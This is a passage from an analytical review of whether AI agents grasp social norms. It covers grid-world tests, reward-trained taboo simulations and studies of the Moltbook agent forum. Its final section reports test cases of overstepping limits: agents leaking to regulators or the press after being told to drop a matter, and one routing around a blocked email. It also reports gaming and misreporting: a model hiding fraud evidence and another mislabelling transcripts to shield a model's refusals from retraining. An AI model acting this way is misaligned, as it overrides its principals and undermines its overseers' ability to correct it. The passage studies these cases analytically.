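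The comparison with children is also uneven. In Keupp's experiment, each child decided for herself whether to copy the useless step. In the debate, one small model wrote a message and a module rewrote it. Copying also used up words that the newcomer needed for its answer. The children didn't have to work out a hidden rule from other people's silence.

A fairer test would use one capable model with neutral instructions and give children a version of the same task. For example, a child could join some puppets who hand out stickers only to players who tap the table before asking. One of the puppets also hums. The researchers would record whether the child taps, hums, or does both, and whether she stops humming when she loses a sticker for each hum. A model could play a text version in which it loses points for copying a similar quirk. If children copied the quirk as often as the model did, over-imitation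 in the debate would be no reason to think that models lack something children have.

### A more favourable result

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, found better evidence that a model can separate a norm from a habit. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of *Reading the Room*, also worked on this study. A newcomer enters a simulated public place, such as a café or a library, laid out on a grid. It has a two-step errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Each scene has six to ten agents, including the newcomer, and simple scripts control the others.

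Each community enforces one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving by the left door, queuing in a zigzag, or not moving three turns in a row. An agent that breaks the norm is marked for one turn with a red X that everyone can see. After each of 200 turns, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is. The researchers then test it in new situations without letting it revise its belief. In these tests, the shortest route always breaks the norm, so a newcomer can't pass just by running its errand efficiently.

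| Newcomer | Finished the errand without breaking the norm |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human on each norm | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it was given the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than following it. The human score of 88% is of limited use as a comparison because Li and colleagues report only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm, and an average person would presumably score lower.

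To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely imitating the other agents, the team retested it on the eight norms it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an additional habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm and still followed six of the eight norms perfectly.

This is a stricter test than the quirks in the debate. There, only one member had each quirk, but both followed the rule, so a learner could have found the rule by counting which behaviour was more common. In the grid world, every other agent had the habit, and at least one broke the norm while the newcomer was learning. The habit was therefore at least as common as following the norm, as with the shore path in the village with the well. GPT-5.6 Sol must have used the red X's to tell the habit from the norm.

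So language models can do more than mimic. The evidence is narrow, because it comes from one model and norms it had already mastered. The tasks also differed in ways that favoured the grid world. A red X points to a particular move, whereas "No response." could refer to anything in a message. The grid-world newcomer also knew that there was a norm to find.

It was much worse at learning from others. The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw somebody else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It watched other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, and gave up the belief only when it got a red X itself. Most human participants said they had learned by watching others, or about equally by watching and by making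 mistakes.

A newcomer could do well here without caring what anyone else does, like the village learner that cares only about sanctions. Li and colleagues include an agent's own sanctioning in normative competence, but their newcomers had no way to sanction or correct anyone. The results are therefore evidence that some models can find out what a community punishes, which is necessary for recognising an unfamiliar norm, but not that a model holds others to such a norm.

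Training produced only small gains. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on some norms and tested it on others of the same type. The model never succeeded before training. It succeeded 13.7% of the time after training on both choosing permitted moves and judging other agents' moves, and at most 2% of the time after training on only one of these.

### Learning from reward alone

The models in these experiments had no prior knowledge of the particular norms, but their training text included a great deal about norms in general. Before language models became the usual subject, researchers at DeepMind studied norms using agents trained without text, by reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts its neural network so that it more often does what has earned reward.

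*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) examines why societies have "silly rules", which seem to serve no purpose, such as rules about what to wear on one's head. The preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), describes the simulation in detail. The agents see only pixels, and at first they don't know what a berry is or how to walk towards one.

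A berry is worth four points. One colour of berry is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps later, when it reduces the value of every further berry to one point. An agent that has eaten dozens of berries in the meantime can hardly tell which one poisoned it. A taboo can help, because punishment for eating the berry comes much sooner than the poison's effect.

In some groups, eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and an agent that eats it appears to the others in a different colour. Any agent can fire a beam at another, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. If the target has broken the taboo, the shooter also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. If p is the chance that the target has broken the taboo, the shooter's expected gain is 15p − 20(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

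Other groups had the same taboo and a second one against a harmless berry. Agents in these groups learned to punish and to comply faster and more reliably, and they earned more reward in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues explain that the additional rule produces more violations, which gives agents more practice at punishing. The two taboos look alike to an agent that hasn't yet learned which berry is poisonous, so what it learns from enforcing one helps it enforce the other.

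Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier used a model to suggest a different benefit, that silly rules give members more chances to see whether the group still enforces its rules and so help them decide whether to stay. Both explanations concern how arbitrary rules benefit a group, and they do not require any member to think that eating the harmless berry is wrong.

### Learning what the group punishes

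In Köster's simulation, the environment determines who has broken a rule, whereas in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023), this depends on the agents' own behaviour.

In one of the two games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field that colour fills, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour. But half the agents prefer red and the other half green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Each agent takes the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey after eating, so others can recognise free riders. Agents can also zap each other.

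Each agent has a classifier, a separate network that learns from a public record of who zapped whom in what circumstances. The classifier predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is seeing. The agent receives a small bonus for zapping someone the classifier predicts the group would punish, a larger penalty for zapping anyone else, and neither for not zapping.

This produces a bandwagon effect. If a few agents happen to zap grey neighbours early, the classifiers learn the pattern, more agents join in, and the pattern grows stronger. Groups with classifiers settled on a dominant colour more often and collected more reward than groups without them. They also used zapping differently, but not less. The amount of zapping stayed about the same in the berry game and increased in the other game, which involved cleaning up pollution.

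The resulting norms weren't always good. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred, because a few agents happened to plant blue early on.

The system was also fragile. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning after a while, because otherwise the group's reward rose quickly and then collapsed. A classifier may lose what it learned about how the group treats an offence once agents stop committing it. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than agents without classifiers, but worse than those with access to the full public record.

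### Does rewarded enforcement show norm cognition?

Köster's agents punish offenders who did them no harm, so they are nominally third-party punishers. But they earn 15 points each time, nearly as much as four berries are worth, so they could be punishing for the reward without judging the offence to be wrong. Their behaviour is weak evidence of norm cognition, as is that of the cleaner fish that chases a partner for costing him a meal, because both may be acting only in their own interest.

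This objection becomes more precise if we judge how intrinsic a motive is by how much compliance depends on external reward, as *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests. If researchers removed the 35-point payment, Köster's agents would lose 20 points with every shot, so they should stop firing as they kept learning. If the researchers also stopped the learning, the agents would probably keep firing, but only because their networks could no longer change.

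Vinitsky's agents are a harder case, because the bonus for punishing is part of the agent and not a reward from the environment. It resembles the intrinsic motive in Sripada and Stich's theory. The researchers built it in, so the experiment can't show that such a motive would arise by itself. But natural selection may have given humans a similar motive, and people don't usually think this makes human indignation fake.

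The classifier also distinguishes punished behavior from unusual behavior, which many four-year-olds find difficult. In the village with the well, it would learn that leaving the lid off brings punishment and that coming over the hill doesn't, no matter how many people use the shore path. An agent can therefore make this distinction without being trained on text. This is limited evidence of norm cognition, because the designers chose to have the classifier predict punishment.

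A more serious problem is that these agents enforce and comply for different reasons. They punish others to earn the bonus, but they avoid offences because they are penalized when zapped. Separate parts of each agent perform some of the functions of an "ought", but no single attitude underlies them. An agent that the others couldn't zap would have no reason to plant its share, yet it would go on punishing everyone who didn't. It would therefore fail Wedgwood's test, which concerns one's own conduct. The agents would also do badly if the rule changed, because once the classifier has stopped learning, they can't learn what the group now punishes.

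Human enforcement may sometimes be no more sophisticated. Heyes suggests in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that much of it is very simple. People and other animals tend to like the familiar and dislike the unexpected, so they feel friendlier towards someone who behaves in the usual way. If she is right, Vinitsky's agents are in one respect closer to norm cognition than a person who merely dislikes surprises, because the agents respond to what the group punishes.

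But if the standard were as low as socially learned conformity, even fruit flies would have norms. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a reply to Heyes, mentions female fruit flies that learn to prefer males of a certain colour after watching other females choose them. The preference spreads and becomes a local tradition.

### Later work without sanctions, and without text

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes later agents that infer rules from what experienced agents do, without seeing anyone punished. They use Bayesian inference, starting with a set of possible rules and giving more weight to those that best explain what they see. The agents quickly learned the group's norms, maintained them as members came and went, and could converge on shared norms when the group started with none.

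The agents comply with whatever norms they infer, so the experiment does not explain why anyone would want to comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge this, distinguishing learning what a norm requires from having a motive to follow it. A learner with no sanctions to learn from might also have trouble identifying the norm in the village, where the most common behaviour is not the required one.

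*NormGym* allows a rough comparison between agents with and without text. Li and colleagues trained reinforcement learners from scratch, with a separate network for each norm and a million steps of practice. Depending on the type of network, they succeeded in 8% or 12.7% of tests in a familiar layout, and in 2% in an unfamiliar one. After only 200 steps, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of tests in the familiar layout and 51.3% in the unfamiliar one. So something language models gain from their training greatly helps them learn an unfamiliar norm. It might be a general ability to work out rules, knowledge of how communities treat offenders, or simply better reasoning about space, but the comparison doesn't show which. The reinforcement learners may also just have been poor learners. With the penalties for breaking norms and for collisions switched off, one of them completed every errand.

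### Appropriateness as pattern completion

Several of the researchers who worked on the reward-trained agents have since proposed a theory that does not rely on reward. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define a norm by a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval, meaning one that people repeat because of precedent. A behaviour is normative if such a pattern encourages it or discourages the alternative, and if the pattern is shared among strangers and not just within a family.

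On this theory, people follow norms by completing patterns, much as a language model does, and they can usually do so without working out how they would benefit. Explicit norms, such as laws, are like sentences in a prompt that a model can use. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to somebody, are more like patterns that a model has learned and stored in its network, which it can't easily put into words.

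Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, give the example of Alice, who is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she likes apples, the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that eating apples is forbidden, that continuation becomes less likely. Nobody has to assign a number to the apple or to the penalty for eating it. The researchers contrast this with models such as Köster's and Vinitsky's, in which small changes to the rewards can greatly change the outcome.

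The theory provides a reply to the text confound. If humans also get their norms by absorbing their culture's patterns, we can't deny that a model has norms just because it learned from human text. But that reply needs independent evidence about how people think. The theory also starts with adults who already know their culture, and Leibo and colleagues accept that it explains less about how people acquire that knowledge. It therefore can't explain much about babies or settle whether a model that learned from text ends up in the same state as a child who learned from other people.

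The pattern-completion theory is also hard to test against its rivals. Leibo and colleagues say that it can account for everything that reward can, and that it is better because it is simpler. It avoids having to choose rewards by hand, but it replaces a few numbers with a network trained on a vast amount of human culture, which isn't obviously simpler.

The experiments with hidden norms could help show whether a system only completes patterns in its companions' messages or also tracks approval and disapproval. In the first case, it should copy their quirks along with their rules, as most of the newcomers in the debate did. In the second, it should drop the quirks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the grid world. Leibo and colleagues' theory is compatible with both results, since reactions to an act are part of the pattern too. The theory would yield a firm prediction only if it specified when an actor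 gives more weight to what others do than to how they react.

### Changing the text or looking inside the model

Testing a language model with an invented norm prevents it from recalling the answer, but it can still draw on what it has read about rules, offenders and punishment. Researchers could go further by changing the training text. In the BabyLM Challenge, for example, teams compete to train models on no more than about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might hear by early adolescence. Such models are fairer to compare with children, who learn from far less language than commercial models do. But using less text doesn't remove the confound, because realistic child-directed speech would still contain many examples of people enforcing norms, such as adults telling small children "no" and "we don't do that".

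To remove the confound, researchers would have to filter out passages in which people protest, punish and moralise. Deleting words like "must" and "forbidden" wouldn't be enough, because a model could learn much the same thing from a story in which everyone goes quiet after a guest's remark. If a model trained on well-filtered text still objected to violations of an invented norm, but not to behaviour that was merely unusual, its protest would be much stronger evidence of norm cognition than a commercial model's. If it didn't object, the result would be ambiguous, because the filtering might have prevented the model from developing norm cognition or only from learning the vocabulary to express it.

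Another approach is to look for a difference in how a model internally represents common acts and required ones. Bito and colleagues' work on public and secret votes addressed a different question by comparing two kinds of pressure to conform. A more direct study could have a model read about invented villages where some acts are common and others rare, and where the villagers enforce some of each. The descriptions would avoid words like "must" and "usually". The researchers would then test whether they could tell from the model's internal activity which acts were enforced, using villages and acts that they had not used to develop the method.

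Even if researchers could tell from a model's internal activity which habits it represents as enforced by the village, the model might be storing that information without using it. To test this, they could alter the activity so that the model represented an ordinary habit as one the village enforces. If the model then began to criticise people who dropped the habit, taught it to newcomers and kept to it when nobody was watching, a single internal state would be driving all three behaviours. If only the criticism changed, the state would be more like the classifier in Vinitsky's agents, which affects how an agent treats others but gives it no reason to behave better itself.

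## Objections and reports of wrongdoing by AI agents in open settings

Experiments show what an AI agent does with the options a researcher gives it, but not whether it would object to anything in a situation nobody had arranged. Primatologists face the same limit in the laboratory, which is one reason they also watch apes in the wild. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is watching public websites where they write to one another. Simulated workplaces are closer to the laboratory, but agents in them can still choose from many actions, including doing nothing. In both settings, researchers give up much of the control that made the experiments with the puppet Max informative.

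### A forum for AI agents

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that launched in late January 2026. Humans can read it but are not supposed to post. The agents are language models running inside software, usually OpenClaw, that lets them act without waiting for a request. Many also work for their owners as personal assistants or programmers. Every few hours, OpenClaw prompts them to read the site and decide whether to post or comment in one of its topic communities, called submolts.

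A post on Moltbook may come from an agent acting on its own, an agent whose owner told it what to write, or a person. Researchers therefore can't be as sure of what they are observing as a primatologist watching chimpanzees. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

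Li tried to use the gaps between posts to distinguish agents that ran by themselves from those prompted by humans. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who prompts it at odd moments makes the gaps uneven. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had gaps even enough to suggest that they ran by themselves, and 54.8% had gaps uneven enough to suggest human prompting. Timing is a rough guide, because an agent may post unevenly if it seldom finds anything worth answering, and one that posts regularly may still be following its owner's instructions about what to say.

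### Shared templates

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected about a million posts and three million comments by 148,335 agents from Moltbook's first month. They grouped the posts in each of 189 submolts by meaning, which produced 861 clusters. They then used a small language model to classify whether the ten most typical posts in each cluster showed a clear norm. The model classified 406 clusters (47%), spread over 130 submolts, as showing one.

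Feng and colleagues checked the model's judgement using posts for trading a token called mbc-20, which contain a recognisable piece of code. Clusters that the model had described as token posts consisted almost entirely of posts with this code, and the other clusters contained almost none. This shows that the model can recognise a token post, which is easy, but not that it can tell a norm from a habit. Ten typical posts also don't show what happened to agents that wrote differently. The clusters are only statistical regularities until somebody shows that members treat an agent worse for departing from them.

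Copying alone can produce regularities of this kind. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents that OpenAI was testing in May and June 2026. The agents found that they could edit a small public wiki from inside the test, and used it to share answers. They soon shared conventions too, such as writing "R4" rather than "#4" for the fourth round of a task. An agent's chance of using a form was close to that form's share of those already on the page.

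De Marzo and colleagues then simulated agents that copied in this proportion but had a small tendency to fall back on their own habits. The simulation produced much the same pattern as the real wiki, where each page was fairly consistent but differed from the others. This pattern appeared even though the simulated agents never approved or disapproved of anything. Agents correcting or ignoring entries in the wrong form would be evidence of a norm on the wiki.

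### Complaints about token posts

Feng and colleagues also looked for enforcement. On 9 February, 356,389 token posts made up 96% of that day's posts. The researchers searched 160 submolts unrelated to trading for posts that discussed the tokens in ordinary language. Of 886 such posts, 305 (34%) were complaints. They counted 217 as strong, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam", and 88 as soft. The other posts mentioned the tokens without judging them.

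No researcher asked for these complaints, so in that respect they are more like children scolding Max than like anything in the punishment games. But the analysis lacks a control condition, such as submolts devoted to tokens, where a token post breaks no rule. If the same agents accepted token posts there and complained about them elsewhere, a general dislike of such posts couldn't explain the difference. Feng and colleagues can't make this comparison because they left the 29 submolts about trading out of the analysis.

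The agents that complained may not have been bystanders either. Complaints appeared in 30 of the 60 submolts that discussed the tokens even though nobody had posted tokens there, which Feng and colleagues interpret as enforcement across communities. However, one soft complaint was "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the code in the token posts. An agent with a feed like that is directly affected by the posts, even if it complains in a submolt that has none. People also often complain about spam in the human forums that models learn from.

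The platform, rather than the complaints, seems to have stopped the flood. In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of the site made a week apart and found that the platform had deleted 57,093 posts, most of them spam. They also report that agents coined the term "LinkedIn Molty" to criticise generic, inauthentic posts, which is closer to a sanction by the agents themselves. Researchers could check whether agents given this label then got fewer replies or changed how they wrote.

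### Warnings after instructions

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, asked how agents respond when others tell them to do things. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents, and classed 7,173 of the posts (18.4%) as "action-inducing". Comments on these posts were more likely than comments on other posts to contain warnings, which Manik and Wang call norm enforcement. They call the difference significant, but show the rates only in a chart and describe no statistical test.

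The result also depends on keyword matching. A post counted as action-inducing if it contained even one word such as "use", "run" or "should", so many of these posts were presumably harmless. A comment counted as norm enforcement if it contained a word like "unsafe" or "risky". If one agent wrote that everyone should scan downloads for malware and another replied that unscanned downloads are risky, the reply would count as enforcement even though it agreed with the post.

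Even a real warning isn't necessarily an objection. Someone who shouts that the ice is thin isn't accusing the skater of breaking a rule. It would be more informative to separate warnings that the advice is dangerous to follow from claims that the other agent shouldn't have given it.

### How much do the owners' instructions explain?

Owners can write an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules into text files that the agent reads when it starts running. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), this makes a Moltbook agent more like a programmable persona than an independent actor, although some owners give their agents a lot of freedom. An agent's complaint about spam may therefore reflect its owner's dislike of spam.

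Feng and colleagues found some evidence against such tight control by comparing what agents wrote with their public self-descriptions. Only 6% of posts and 11% of comments matched the agent's description more closely than 95% of random pairings did, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But an agent's public description may differ from the instructions its owner gave it.

In an experiment published in May 2026 as *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by running 13 of their own agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent had the default settings. Four had different personality files, four ran on different models, and four had different operating rules, which set how carefully they checked an action before taking it and whether they kept a memory. The researchers counted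 phrases of disagreement, such as "I disagree", "however" and "but".

| What differed from the default | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8 |
| Personality file | 3.2 to 32.7 |
| Model | 13.6 to 20.2 |
| Operating rules and memory | 4.8 to 7.0 |

The highest figure came from Contrarian, an agent instructed in its personality file to be argumentative, and the lowest from Oracle, which was instructed to speak rarely. So a personality file can triple the rate of disagreement, while changing the model at most doubled it. However, each setting had only one agent, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The word "but" is also a poor sign of protest.

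Even the default settings encourage agents to object, since the standard personality file includes the line "You're allowed to disagree". Wilson and colleagues also instructed all 13 agents to comment on posts in every session, so an objection from an agent with these instructions is not spontaneous.

The experiment shows that instructions strongly affect how often an agent disagrees, but not what it disagrees with. An argumentative person may still know which acts break the rules. Researchers could put copies of one agent, with the same files, into two submolts whose members penalise different things. If the copies objected to different acts, their instructions alone couldn't explain the difference.

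### Agents that report their users

Some agents in simulated workplaces have gone beyond complaining and reported wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the model behaved in tests, describes one case. The model was managing information for a fictional drug company when it found plans to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. A user had asked it only a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed a summary of the evidence to regulators and copied in a news organisation.

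Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4 frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of their systems, when the users were doing something seriously wrong, it had the tools to act, and its instructions included a phrase like "take initiative" or "act boldly". In one case, its instructions told it to act boldly in service of its values and to follow its conscience, even against routine procedures. Subtler instructions led to similar but somewhat less extreme actions.

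Anthropic reports that a search of 414 audit transcripts found 58 cases in which Claude Opus 4 took surprising, high-impact actions without a direct request, and between 36 and 45 cases for each of three other Claude models. Not all of these actions were reports of wrongdoing. Anthropic gives no separate rate for each kind of instruction.

Later studies used an auditing tool called Petri. Anthropic explains that in Petri, one model simulates a realistic environment for the model under test and another scores the transcript. The Decoder reports that in one Petri case study, models came across apparent misconduct in fictional organisations. Whether they disclosed it depended heavily on how much autonomy their role gave them and how complicit the organisation's leaders were.

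*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 13 newer models. The agent worked at an AI company and found evidence that a public safety claim was misleading. The company's leaders reviewed its concern and told it to drop the matter. Agents sent confidential information outside the company without permission in only 9 of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of its 20 runs, six models once each, and the other six never.

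Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the models that never disclosed, but it had disclosed more often in earlier versions of the scenario, where a human intermediary played a more active part. Small changes to the scenario can evidently have a large effect on disclosure. The low rates therefore don't show that newer models are less inclined to report wrongdoing than Claude Opus 4 was, because Claude Opus 4 was tested with a different scenario and different instructions.

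The count also leaves out disclosures that a model made through a human. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the email. The model then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies.

A model may recognise wrongdoing without reporting it to outsiders. OpenAI forbids its models to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and Anthropic instructs Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue. In many of the runs where agents disclosed nothing to outsiders, they objected internally, preserved evidence or discussed reporting outside. These internal objections are arguably better evidence of protest than the rare leaks, because a conscientious employee would try them first.

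### Is reporting a kind of punishment?

The assistant at the drug company resembles a third-party punisher in some ways. The hidden side effects did not harm it, whereas a male cleaner fish that chases a cheating female has lost a meal because she cheated. Nobody gave the assistant a list of options that included punishment, although its instructions came close to inviting it to act.

But the email presented the matter as a danger to patients, so the model may have been trying to protect them rather than punish the company. Similarly, a chimpanzee that stops a fight may care only about whoever is getting hurt. Researchers could separate the two motives by testing the model with a fraud whose harm is done and can't recur. Reporting it would protect nobody, so a model that still reported it would be acting more like a punisher, though it might also just be continuing a familiar story about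 a whistleblower.

The case study that The Decoder describes includes something like the control condition in the daxing game. Models sometimes tried to report acts that the scenario explicitly described as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. The researchers suggest that the models were responding to cues in the story rather than weighing the harm. A model that reported harmless acts as often as real crimes would not be tracking wrongdoing, but if it reported crimes far more often, it would resemble a child who sees too many rules but still objects most when real ones are broken.

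Models also help with the kind of wrongdoing they sometimes report. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, the agent worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and had quietly paid himself $35,000. In one run, GPT-5.5 warned investors not to trust his figures, even though he had told it to stop. But in 13 of its 20 scored runs, it changed company records in ways that could hide the evidence. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) also reports agents covering up fraud and violent crime when a company's interests conflicted with the law.

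This is hard to reconcile with a stable attitude that fraud is wrong, since on Wedgwood's account such an attitude should at least stop the model from taking part. But the model may not always have noticed the fraud. In the cover-up that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, GPT-5.5 never mentioned that it was concealing anything. Researchers should therefore count only runs in which the model identified the wrongdoing before deciding what to do.

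A more tightly controlled experiment by Lynch and colleagues tested whether models would shield another model from a penalty. The models had to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, to help with work such as mass surveillance, and the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that developers would use the "non-compliant" label to train such refusals away, and 3% of the time when told that they would penalise the opposite label.

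The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Protecting those who do the right thing can help maintain a norm, just as punishment can. Models from other companies gave the wrong label much less often, but Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.
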